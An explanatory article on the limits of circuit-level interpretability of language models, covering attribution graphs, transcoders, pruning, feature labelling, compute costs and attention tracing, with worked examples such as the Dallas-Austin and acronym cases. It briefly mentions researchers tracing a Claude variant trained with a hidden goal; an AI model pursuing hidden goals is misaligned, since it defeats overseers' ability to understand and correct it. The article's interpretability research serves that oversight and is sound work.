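# Limits of circuit-level analysis of language models: cost per prompt, task coverage, and how circuits form in training

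## What is a circuit in a language model, and how is one traced?

Circuit analysis aims to explain how a language model arrives at its output. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic operations, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of it. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and those numbers come with no explanation. Analysts therefore search the trained network for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a particular behaviour. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the interest in the field to AI safety, because researchers hope that seeing a model's inner workings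 will help them detect and control behaviour that matters.

The method has worked on a number of behaviours, but it has limits. An expert can spend hours reading the trace of one short response. Researchers have analysed only a small, selected set of tasks. Describing the circuits in a trained model also does not explain how they formed during training. These limits come from what a model is made of and how analysts study it.

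### Inside a language model

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It generates one token per run, then adds that token to the end of the input for the next run. Each run produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these logits into probabilities.

Most language models today are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as a vector standing for the token itself. The rest of the model is a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

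new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Because the layers only add to the stream, its final value is the sum of the original token vector and the contributions of all the parts. One can therefore ask how much each part contributed to a given logit, which is roughly the question circuit analysis tries to answer.

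Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each attention layer has several of them side by side. A head first computes a weight for each pair of positions by comparing their streams. The table of these weights is the attention pattern, and researchers say that a position "attends" to the positions where its weights are large. The head then adds to the stream at position i the sum

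Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and W is a fixed matrix. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the two halves of the job come apart: A settles where the information comes from, and W settles what the head carries over. A depends on the text in a complicated way. Hold A still, though, and the rest is linear, so that doubling the input doubles the output. The tracing method described further down depends on this.

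A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function replaced negative numbers with zero.

Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers in these matrices. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the process: the weights start out random, the model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. The algorithm is a form of gradient descent. It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the prediction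 error, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Nobody steers this process towards a particular internal design. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end in different weights. Engineers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers examine the model as it was at earlier stages.

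A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers its parts output, change with each prompt. Researchers can record both, and they can run experiments by overwriting them.

### Induction heads

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a piece of a model's computational graph whose nodes and arrows jointly contribute to some behaviour. Each node in the graph is a part of the model, and each arrow is a route by which one part's output reaches another.

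The simplest circuit that does something useful has two attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". The first head, in an earlier layer, is a previous-token head. It copies information about the preceding token into each position, so the residual stream at "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came just before. The second head, in a later layer, acts at the final "Aunt". It uses the information from the first head to attend to positions preceded by "Aunt", which leads it to "Sally". It then copies "Sally" forward and raises its logit. Strictly, only the second head is the induction head, although people often use the name for the pair.

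The pair completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B] for more or less any A and B, so it amounts to a small algorithm rather than a memorised table of word pairs. It needs at least two layers, because the second head uses information that the first has added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer toy models without MLPs, but not in one-layer models. In bigger models, the mechanism can't easily be identified directly from the weight matrices, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use a behavioural test. They give the model a sequence of random tokens twice and check whether, during the repeat, a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely. Because the tokens are random, a head that merely copies plausible-looking words would fail.

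### Circuits made of whole components

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied the approach to more natural language. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John". They explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads in 7 classes. For instance, name-mover heads output the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the name of the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model, reports 79.7% accuracy on the task.

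Researchers find such a circuit through ablation and patching. Ablating a head means removing its activity, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. To patch a head, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, records the head's activation, and inserts it into a run on a second prompt, for example one with different names. If the output shifts towards the answer that fits the first prompt, the head carries information that affects the choice. Repeating this over many heads and many prompts of the same task separates the heads that matter from the rest. This evidence is causal, but a small effect from an ablation does not prove that the part was unused. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have seen other components take over the function of a part they had switched off.

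Once there is a candidate circuit, one ablates everything outside it and measures how well the remainder performs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the score, in a form that goes back to earlier work, as

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", averaged over the prompts, and "nothing" means a model with every node ablated. A circuit that fully recovers the behaviour scores 1. The companion measure, completeness, tests whether the behaviour vanishes when the circuit is ablated and everything else is kept. A perfect circuit scores 0 on this measure. Wang and colleagues used both measures, also checked the circuit for unnecessary parts, and reported that the results supported their explanation but pointed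 to remaining gaps in it.

Researchers who work this way in effect define a behaviour by a dataset of similar prompts, and the circuit is whatever set of components recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Barez and colleagues call these "capability" circuits, though "component-level" is a plainer name.

### From neurons to features

Whole heads and layers are coarse units. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a large component plays many unrelated roles across the text a model handles, so its role on one task is weak evidence of what else it does. Neurons are the obvious finer unit, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that have no evident connection.

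The most popular explanation for polysemantic neurons, which each take part in many concepts, is superposition. This is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, and a little overlap does little harm if few concepts are active at a time. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons for all its concepts, so their existence doesn't prove superposition. Arora and colleagues question whether neurons need to be replaced as the units of circuits. In their experiments, circuits made of MLP neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits made of the substitutes that researchers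 had devised.

Those substitutes are features, which are directions or units in the model's internal activity that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues also require that turning a feature up or down changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. The weights aren't known in advance, so researchers train an auxiliary network to find them, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of its units at zero on any given token. The idea is that a rarely active unit will often respond to a single, nameable concept.

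### A graph for one prompt

Features make a second kind of circuit analysis possible. It starts from a single prompt and a single output token instead of a task, and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on that prompt and how they led to the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method in full.

The first step, done once per model, is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers with sparsely active features. A feature at layer 5, for example, takes its input from the residual stream at layer 5 and contributes to the imitated MLP output of layer 5 and every later layer. If each feature contributed only to its own layer, a concept that persists through the model would tend to appear as a long chain of near-identical features, each activating the next. Training minimises the squared difference between the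 imitated and true MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features. For a small 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest had 30 million, with 235 active. The imitation was far from perfect, with a normalised error of about 11.5% for the test model and 21.7% for Haiku.

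Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which on its own is only a rough copy of the original. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had limited these to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting ones. The analyst therefore builds a closer copy for the prompt under study, called the local replacement model. It fixes the attention patterns, and the denominators used to rescale the residual stream before each layer, at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds back whatever the transcoder did not reproduce at each layer and position. These corrections become error nodes in the graph, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own and cannot be interpreted.

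After this repair, the copy's activations and logits exactly equal the original's. Because the repair guarantees this match, it is not evidence that both reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the two agree but may diverge as soon as something changes.

Now the analyst can compute the edges. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

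edge(s → t) = activation of s × linear weight from s to t

The linear weight sums every direct route from s to t, whether it stays at one token position or passes through frozen attention heads. In an invented example, two features with activations of 4 and 2 feed a third with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The edges are 2 and −0.5, and the third feature's input is their sum, 1.5. The third feature is active if this input exceeds its threshold.

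A transformer's nonlinearity comes from its MLP layers, attention patterns and rescaling. If the attention patterns could change, a change in one feature could alter how much of another feature's output reached the target. Their effects would then depend on each other, and there would be no single right way to divide the result between them. With the attention patterns and rescaling denominators frozen at their values for this prompt, and the transcoder replacing the MLPs, only addition and multiplication by constants lie between one feature and the next. Each feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on the same property for models that handle images as well as text, with a separate transcoder for each layer. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions but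 not why the heads moved it. For the Aunt Sally sentence, it shows little more than "Sally" leading to "Sally".

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. At the default settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The analyst then labels the remaining features, mainly by looking at passages of text on which they are active, and groups those that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. This work is done by hand and is slow. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which the analyst tests by suppressing or boosting features in that model and observing the effects.

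### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduces the method with a simple example. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data, and the output alone doesn't show which happened.

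In the attribution graph, features for Dallas feed a supernode for Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed another supernode, which the researchers label "say a capital" because it promotes the names of capitals as the next token. Texas and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin", which raises the logit of the answer. So the graph contains the two-step route, along with a shortcut that runs in parallel.

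Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups, then intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited one group at a time by clamping its features to a negative multiple of their usual value. Inhibiting Dallas reduced the activity of the Texas features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and left Texas steady. Inhibiting "say a capital" directly made the model continue with something other than a capital. These results do not all confirm the graph equally well, because the technique holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the effects on other features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on the effects on the model's output.

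The most telling test replaced the internal step for Texas with one for another state. If the answer passes through that step, the model should then give the other state's capital. The researchers traced a second prompt, with Oakland instead of Dallas, and found a matching graph with features for California and "say Sacramento". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states could also change the answer, but some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

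Arora and colleagues later repeated the analysis on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using its own MLP neurons instead of a transcoder. An automatic trace of a similar question about Dallas returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand. These fell into six groups much like those in the earlier graph. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. The intermediate Texas step is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the transcoder. The grouping is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions and already knew which groups the earlier work had found.

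## Why can tracing one response take hours?

Arora and colleagues chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand for the Dallas question, which is a small sample of the manual work behind a finished trace. When Anthropic announced its attribution graph method in March 2025, it estimated in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that each graph takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt is only tens of words long.

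This is the developers' own estimate and doesn't come from a timed study. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though follow-up experiments can take longer. These times are for cases where the method worked. Only about a quarter of the prompts they tried gave them satisfying insight, so the time spent per usable explanation must be higher. They also warn that the software for browsing graphs takes some time to learn, so a newcomer would probably be slower.

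Later estimates are similar, perhaps because they share a source. A LessWrong forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, repeats an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst, from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs. The post's author spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand, though partly to look for a better method. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two researcher-hours, citing Lindsey and colleagues. There seems to be no published measurement, so "hours" is best read as an order of magnitude. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations lists as an open question how to measure the time from noticing a behaviour to finding the correct explanation.

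Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing a graph still takes drastically less time than the earlier approach of starting a research project from scratch, guessing a mechanism and designing experiments to test the guess. But after hours of tracing, a researcher has explained the choice of only one output token.

### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate tracing with an invented organisation. Their 18-layer test model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The model's vocabulary has a special token for capital letters, so "DAG" counts as one token and one graph covers the whole answer. If the model had produced the letters separately, the analyst would have needed three graphs.

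The finished diagram is easy to follow, with three main paths that start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, which the researchers label "say D_", "say _A" and so on. These feed "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of the answer. A few other features, which respond to being inside an acronym or inside one that begins with N, also promote the answer.

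Even a short prompt produces a raw graph with thousands of nodes. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and a feature gets a separate node at each position where it is active.

### Pruning

The pruning program has to rank nodes by their influence on the answer, including influence that passes through other nodes. It starts by ignoring the sign of every edge, so that a feature which suppresses the answer counts as much as one which promotes it. Then it divides each edge by the total entering its target, which turns the edges into shares that add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

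B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct edges, the second covers two-step paths, and so on.

Suppose the answer gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q, and P gets half of its own input from Q. Q's total influence is 0.4 directly plus 0.6 × 0.5 through P, or 0.7. P's total influence is 0.6, so Q ranks higher even though its direct edge is weaker.

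The program keeps the highest-ranked nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, by default 80%. It then prunes the edges in a similar way, with a default of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They picked the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for a second acronym prompt at four thresholds. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG". The last column below gives the largest number of connections that could remain, calculated as n(n − 1)/2 for n nodes.

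| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness | Possible connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 1,485 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 351 |

Completeness here is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from nodes still in the graph, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the answer. Pruned nodes count as unexplained, as error nodes do. (The completeness score for component-level circuits is a different measure with the same name.)

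Early cuts to the graph reduce completeness only slightly, but later ones remove more of it. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. An analyst who wants a graph that fits on one screen therefore has to remove nodes that contribute substantially to completeness, because keeping them leaves far more to read.

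A graph of 55 nodes is also fairly small. Ameisen and colleagues say that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, even though pruning typically cuts the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The count also depends heavily on the model and the transcoder. Patel and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with transcoders that each cover a single layer. At a threshold of 0.7, where the acronym graph had 27 nodes, theirs had about 585 features. They had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to get 40 to 80 features. The LessWrong post reports 4,000 to 6,000 features after pruning for a cross-layer transcoder on the same model, and Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, also describe circuits with thousands of nodes for short prompts.

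### Labelling the features

Each node is initially identified only by a number. To find out what it represents, the analyst reads text passages on which the feature was active, some strongly and some weakly, and a list of the output tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses, then writes a label. At an assumed one minute per node, labeling 137 nodes would take more than two hours, so analysts who finish in one or two hours presumably don't give every node the same attention. They start with the most influential nodes and follow the paths that look promising.

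An analyst can label some features in seconds. Those in early layers often respond to one particular word, such as "digital", and those in late layers often promote one particular token. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the passages that activate them may not be enough to label them. The analyst then also has to look at which features feed into the unknown one and which it feeds into, so its label depends on the labels of its neighbours. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with automatically generated labels, but generally found human ones more reliable.

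People also mislabel features. Addition is the one case in which Ameisen and colleagues could check how often they had done so, because they could list every relevant input, which isn't possible for most features in a language model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. They report that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from text passages alone.

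One feature seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5" because a number ending in 5 tended to come next in the passages where it was active. The full plot showed that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. An "ends in 5" feature would also respond to 7 + 8 or 12 + 13. The passages fit both labels because they showed what followed the feature's activity more clearly than what caused it.

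This may look like a small slip, but the two kinds of feature sit at different stages of the calculation. A feature that reads the two numbers directly receives one contribution from the first and another from the second, and is active if they add up to more than its threshold. Write h(a, b) for that total, measured from the threshold. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the two numbers. Something in between has to respond to particular combinations, and the feature for 6 and 9 is one of these intermediate steps. Call it a sum feature and the explanation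 loses the step at which the two numbers are combined.

The researchers made other kinds of mistakes too. They had trouble distinguishing features that track the rough size of a sum at different levels of precision, and some features appeared to respond only to a few inputs when those inputs were simply very common in the text collection. They expect labels to be worse in vaguer domains, such as refusing requests, which involves dozens of slightly different features. That seems right, since nobody can list every request a model might refuse and plot them on a grid. But they also found that imperfect labels were good enough to reveal a lot of structure, and a label that is wrong in detail may do no harm if the explanation doesn't depend on that detail.

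### Grouping them and telling a story

The graph still has too many labelled nodes to serve as an explanation, so the analyst groups them into supernodes. In the first acronym graph, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers merge them because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

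Such near-duplicates are common because transcoders tend to divide a concept more finely than the analyst needs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a single "say 'during'" feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger transcoders were narrower still. A better transcoder can therefore leave the analyst with more features to group together.

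How features should be grouped also changes from one prompt to the next. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part is relevant to a question about the state capital, but the legal part might matter most for a question about Texan courts, and the analyst would then have to put the feature in a different group. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the researchers placed in the Jordan group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Labels from an earlier graph help somewhat, but the analyst has to sort the features again for each new prompt.

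Many nodes end up in no group. Patel and colleagues examined 15 hand-annotated graphs, all from Gemma 2 2B. On average, the annotators had sorted about 34 features into between six and seven supernodes, out of roughly 585 features left after pruning at the study's threshold. Some of the ungrouped features are what Lindsey and colleagues call "boring" circuitry. In an arithmetic prompt, for example, many features indicate only that the text is about numbers, and many others make a number more likely as the next token. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it gets the right number. Deciding that a node is boring also takes judgement, and a reader of the finished diagram can't see the nodes the analyst dismissed.

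Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically, for instance by the similarity of their outputs or connections, but found that no single rule produced all the groupings they needed. More recent systems use a language model to group the features. The groups and the arrows between them make up the hypothesis. For the acronym, the hypothesis is that each of the three words separately contributes its initial and later features combine them.

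### Testing the hypothesis

The one or two hours cover the work up to this point, and the test comes on top.

For the acronym, the researchers suppressed one supernode at a time by setting each of its features to the negative of its normal value in the original model. The results broadly matched the diagram. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for saying its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

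But each test involves choices, such as how strong to make the intervention, and a poor choice can make a correct hypothesis look false. When the researchers reversed "say _A" at its normal strength, the answer hardly changed. This supernode contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and it affects the answer only through "say DA_". An effect appeared when they reversed it at five times the strength. Without the stronger test, an analyst might have concluded that the arrow in the diagram was wrong.

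The other choice is where to stop the intervention, since the technique holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer. The "Analytics" features affect the answer mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. An intervention that extends over those layers holds the later groups at their old values, which blocks the effect it is supposed to measure. Ameisen and colleagues therefore try a range of stopping points and report the one with the largest effect on the answer. This is a sensible way to avoid false negatives, but it also makes the test easier to pass, and they describe their validation as very coarse.

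Interventions can't always answer the questions that the graph leaves open. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that it changes which tokens the attention heads attend to, but both the graph and the interventions keep the attention patterns frozen. To find out, an analyst has to investigate separately with other methods.

### What the computer costs

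The analyst spends almost none of these hours waiting for a computer. The method requires a lot of computing, but most of it happens before the first prompt.

Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia processor used to train large models. For the 9-billion-parameter version, a transcoder with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours, or roughly 160 days on a single processor. That is about eighteen times as long for a model four and a half times as large, because the bigger transcoder has more features, trains on three times as much text, and needs a separate set of output weights for each feature in every later layer. For that last reason, the memory for these weights grows with the square of the number of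 layers. Storage is also an obstacle. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, saving the activations from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 1 billion tokens of text takes more than 130 terabytes, so most groups keep only a small, constantly refreshed portion.

But one team can train a model's transcoders and let everyone else use them. Anthropic released tracing software for open models in May 2025, and the Gemma version relied on transcoders that a separate project, Gemma Scope, had already trained (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The software's page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, offers a tutorial that runs on processors Google provides for free. However, a model that differs enough from the original may need a new transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 10 million features for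 a variant of Claude that had a hidden goal.

Each graph then takes a smaller amount of computation. To find the edges into a node, the computer runs backwards through the model from that node and records how strongly each earlier node feeds it. It does this once per node, so the computation is proportional to the number of active features in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues limited one of their evaluations to 260 prompts because of this. To reduce the computation, they can build a graph outwards from the answer, always expanding the most influential node next, and stop when they have enough.

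People can make graphs far faster than they can read them. Visitors to Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 by the time of the 2025 review. At one to two hours each, reading them all would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours, or three and a half to seven years of full-time work for one analyst. Presumably nobody has studied most of them that closely.

### What happens when the text gets longer

Everything above concerns prompts of a few dozen tokens. The following numbers illustrate how the size of a graph grows with the length of the text. They come from simple arithmetic, not published measurements.

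Take a prompt of 30 tokens with 100 active features at each. The graph has 30 × 100 = 3,000 feature nodes, and the number of pairs among them is

3,000 × 2,999 / 2 ≈ 4.5 million

This is an upper bound on the number of edges in a graph of that size. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token to an earlier one, which rules out about half of the pairs. Many of the rest are too weak to matter. The result is still consistent with the "millions" that Ameisen and colleagues report. The bound rises quickly with the number of active features. At 235 per token, the average for the largest Haiku transcoder, the same prompt has 7,050 nodes and about 25 million pairs.

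Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If such a trace has 10,000 tokens, again with 100 features at each, the graph has 1 million nodes and about 500 billion pairs by the last token. The text is 333 times as long as before, but there are about 111,000 times as many pairs. Each backward run through the model also covers more text, so computing time grows faster than the length of the trace.

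That graph covers one output token, and the model has produced 10,000. Some of the computation carries over from one graph to the next. In this kind of transformer, later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the edges among the earlier features stay the same. But the analyst still has to work out which of them matter for each new token. If every token took one to two hours, as in the short prompts, the whole trace would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or five to ten years of full-time work.

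Many tokens only finish a word or a stock phrase, so no one would trace them all. If one token in a hundred is worth explaining, that leaves 100 graphs, which would take 100 to 200 hours. This estimate optimistically assumes that a graph over thousands of tokens takes no longer to read than one over thirty. The analyst would also first need a way to find the 100 tokens worth explaining.

Anthropic also wrote in its 2025 announcement that to trace the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning, researchers would have to improve both the method and how they make sense of its results, perhaps with help from AI. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say it is unknown whether a few token positions dominate the graph of a long text or the computation is spread across many. If a few dominate, pruning could bring even a very long trace down to a readable size, but otherwise a readable graph would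 have to leave out most of the computation.

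## How much of the model's computation does a finished trace explain?

Hours of work on a short prompt often end without an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they succeeded on about a quarter of prompts, though they say the rate is hard to measure precisely. They also built the method and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying.

The published case studies all come from the quarter of attempts that succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. Each case shows that a mechanism exists in some context, not that it is typical. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

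A missing step is hard to interpret, as one of their best-known cases shows. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were already active at the line break before the second line. The researchers took this as evidence that the model plans its rhymes, but they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

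### Scoring a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, completeness and the replacement score, to measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. Completeness is the weighted share of explained inputs, already used to compare pruned graphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from the prompt to the answer that run entirely through features.

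Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its own input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from another error node. The unbroken path carries 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the influence, so the replacement score is 0.6. For completeness, the answer has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, its influence on the answer:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78

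Completeness gives partial credit for a path that an error node interrupts, and the replacement score doesn't.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer test model completes with "telephone". They compare the cross-layer transcoder with a set of per-layer transcoders, whose features each write only to their own layer. Each of the two setups had 10 million features in total.

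| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Completeness is almost the same for both types of transcoder, so the gap in replacement probably comes mainly from path length. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If a path keeps about 80% of its influence at each step, 2.3 steps leave 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60. At 78% per step, 3.7 steps leave 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. These rough estimates are close to the measured replacement scores. A transcoder can therefore raise its replacement score by skipping steps that the original model takes.

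A replacement score of 0.61 does not mean that the graph explains 61% of the computation, because the score takes the attention patterns as given and counts a feature as explained even if nobody can say what it represents. The score also describes the graph before the analyst reduces it to a handful of supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the reduced diagrams, because those diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting.

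One result from a related method indicates how low such a score might be. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits out of features for whole tasks. The circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 is full recovery.

### Frozen attention

A graph with frozen attention patterns doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, and on some prompts that is the part that needs explaining. The graph for the Aunt Sally sentence, for instance, doesn't show how the model used the repeated "Aunt" to find the name. Earlier methods could explain this in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a step backwards here.

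In their second example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to a feature active on tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model selected 1945. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option. They report many other prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless.

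Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score and then converts the scores into attention weights. If features describe the residual stream at both positions, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ Mᵢⱼ bⱼ + terms for biases and errors

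Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the position that attends, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position it may attend to, and Mᵢⱼ is a number that depends on the head and the two features. The analyst sorts the terms by size and examines the largest. With 100 active features at each position, each score has 10,000 terms.

The analyst also has to know which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge between distant layers can pass through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing an activation instead of imitating a layer. They trained one on the residual stream at each layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so no edge could pass through more than one head in a row.

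In the Aunt Sally sentence, researchers found that the relevant heads combined two rules, one for attending to any name and another for attending to names of aunts or uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what those heads received at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

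For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens where the "correct answer" features were active. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice.

The method also revealed a mechanism that the older graphs would not have shown. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from features on "banana", and differences in that input did not explain why the answers differed. But different sets of heads carried the input. One set attends when the colour and the object match, and another when they don't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in what these heads received, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

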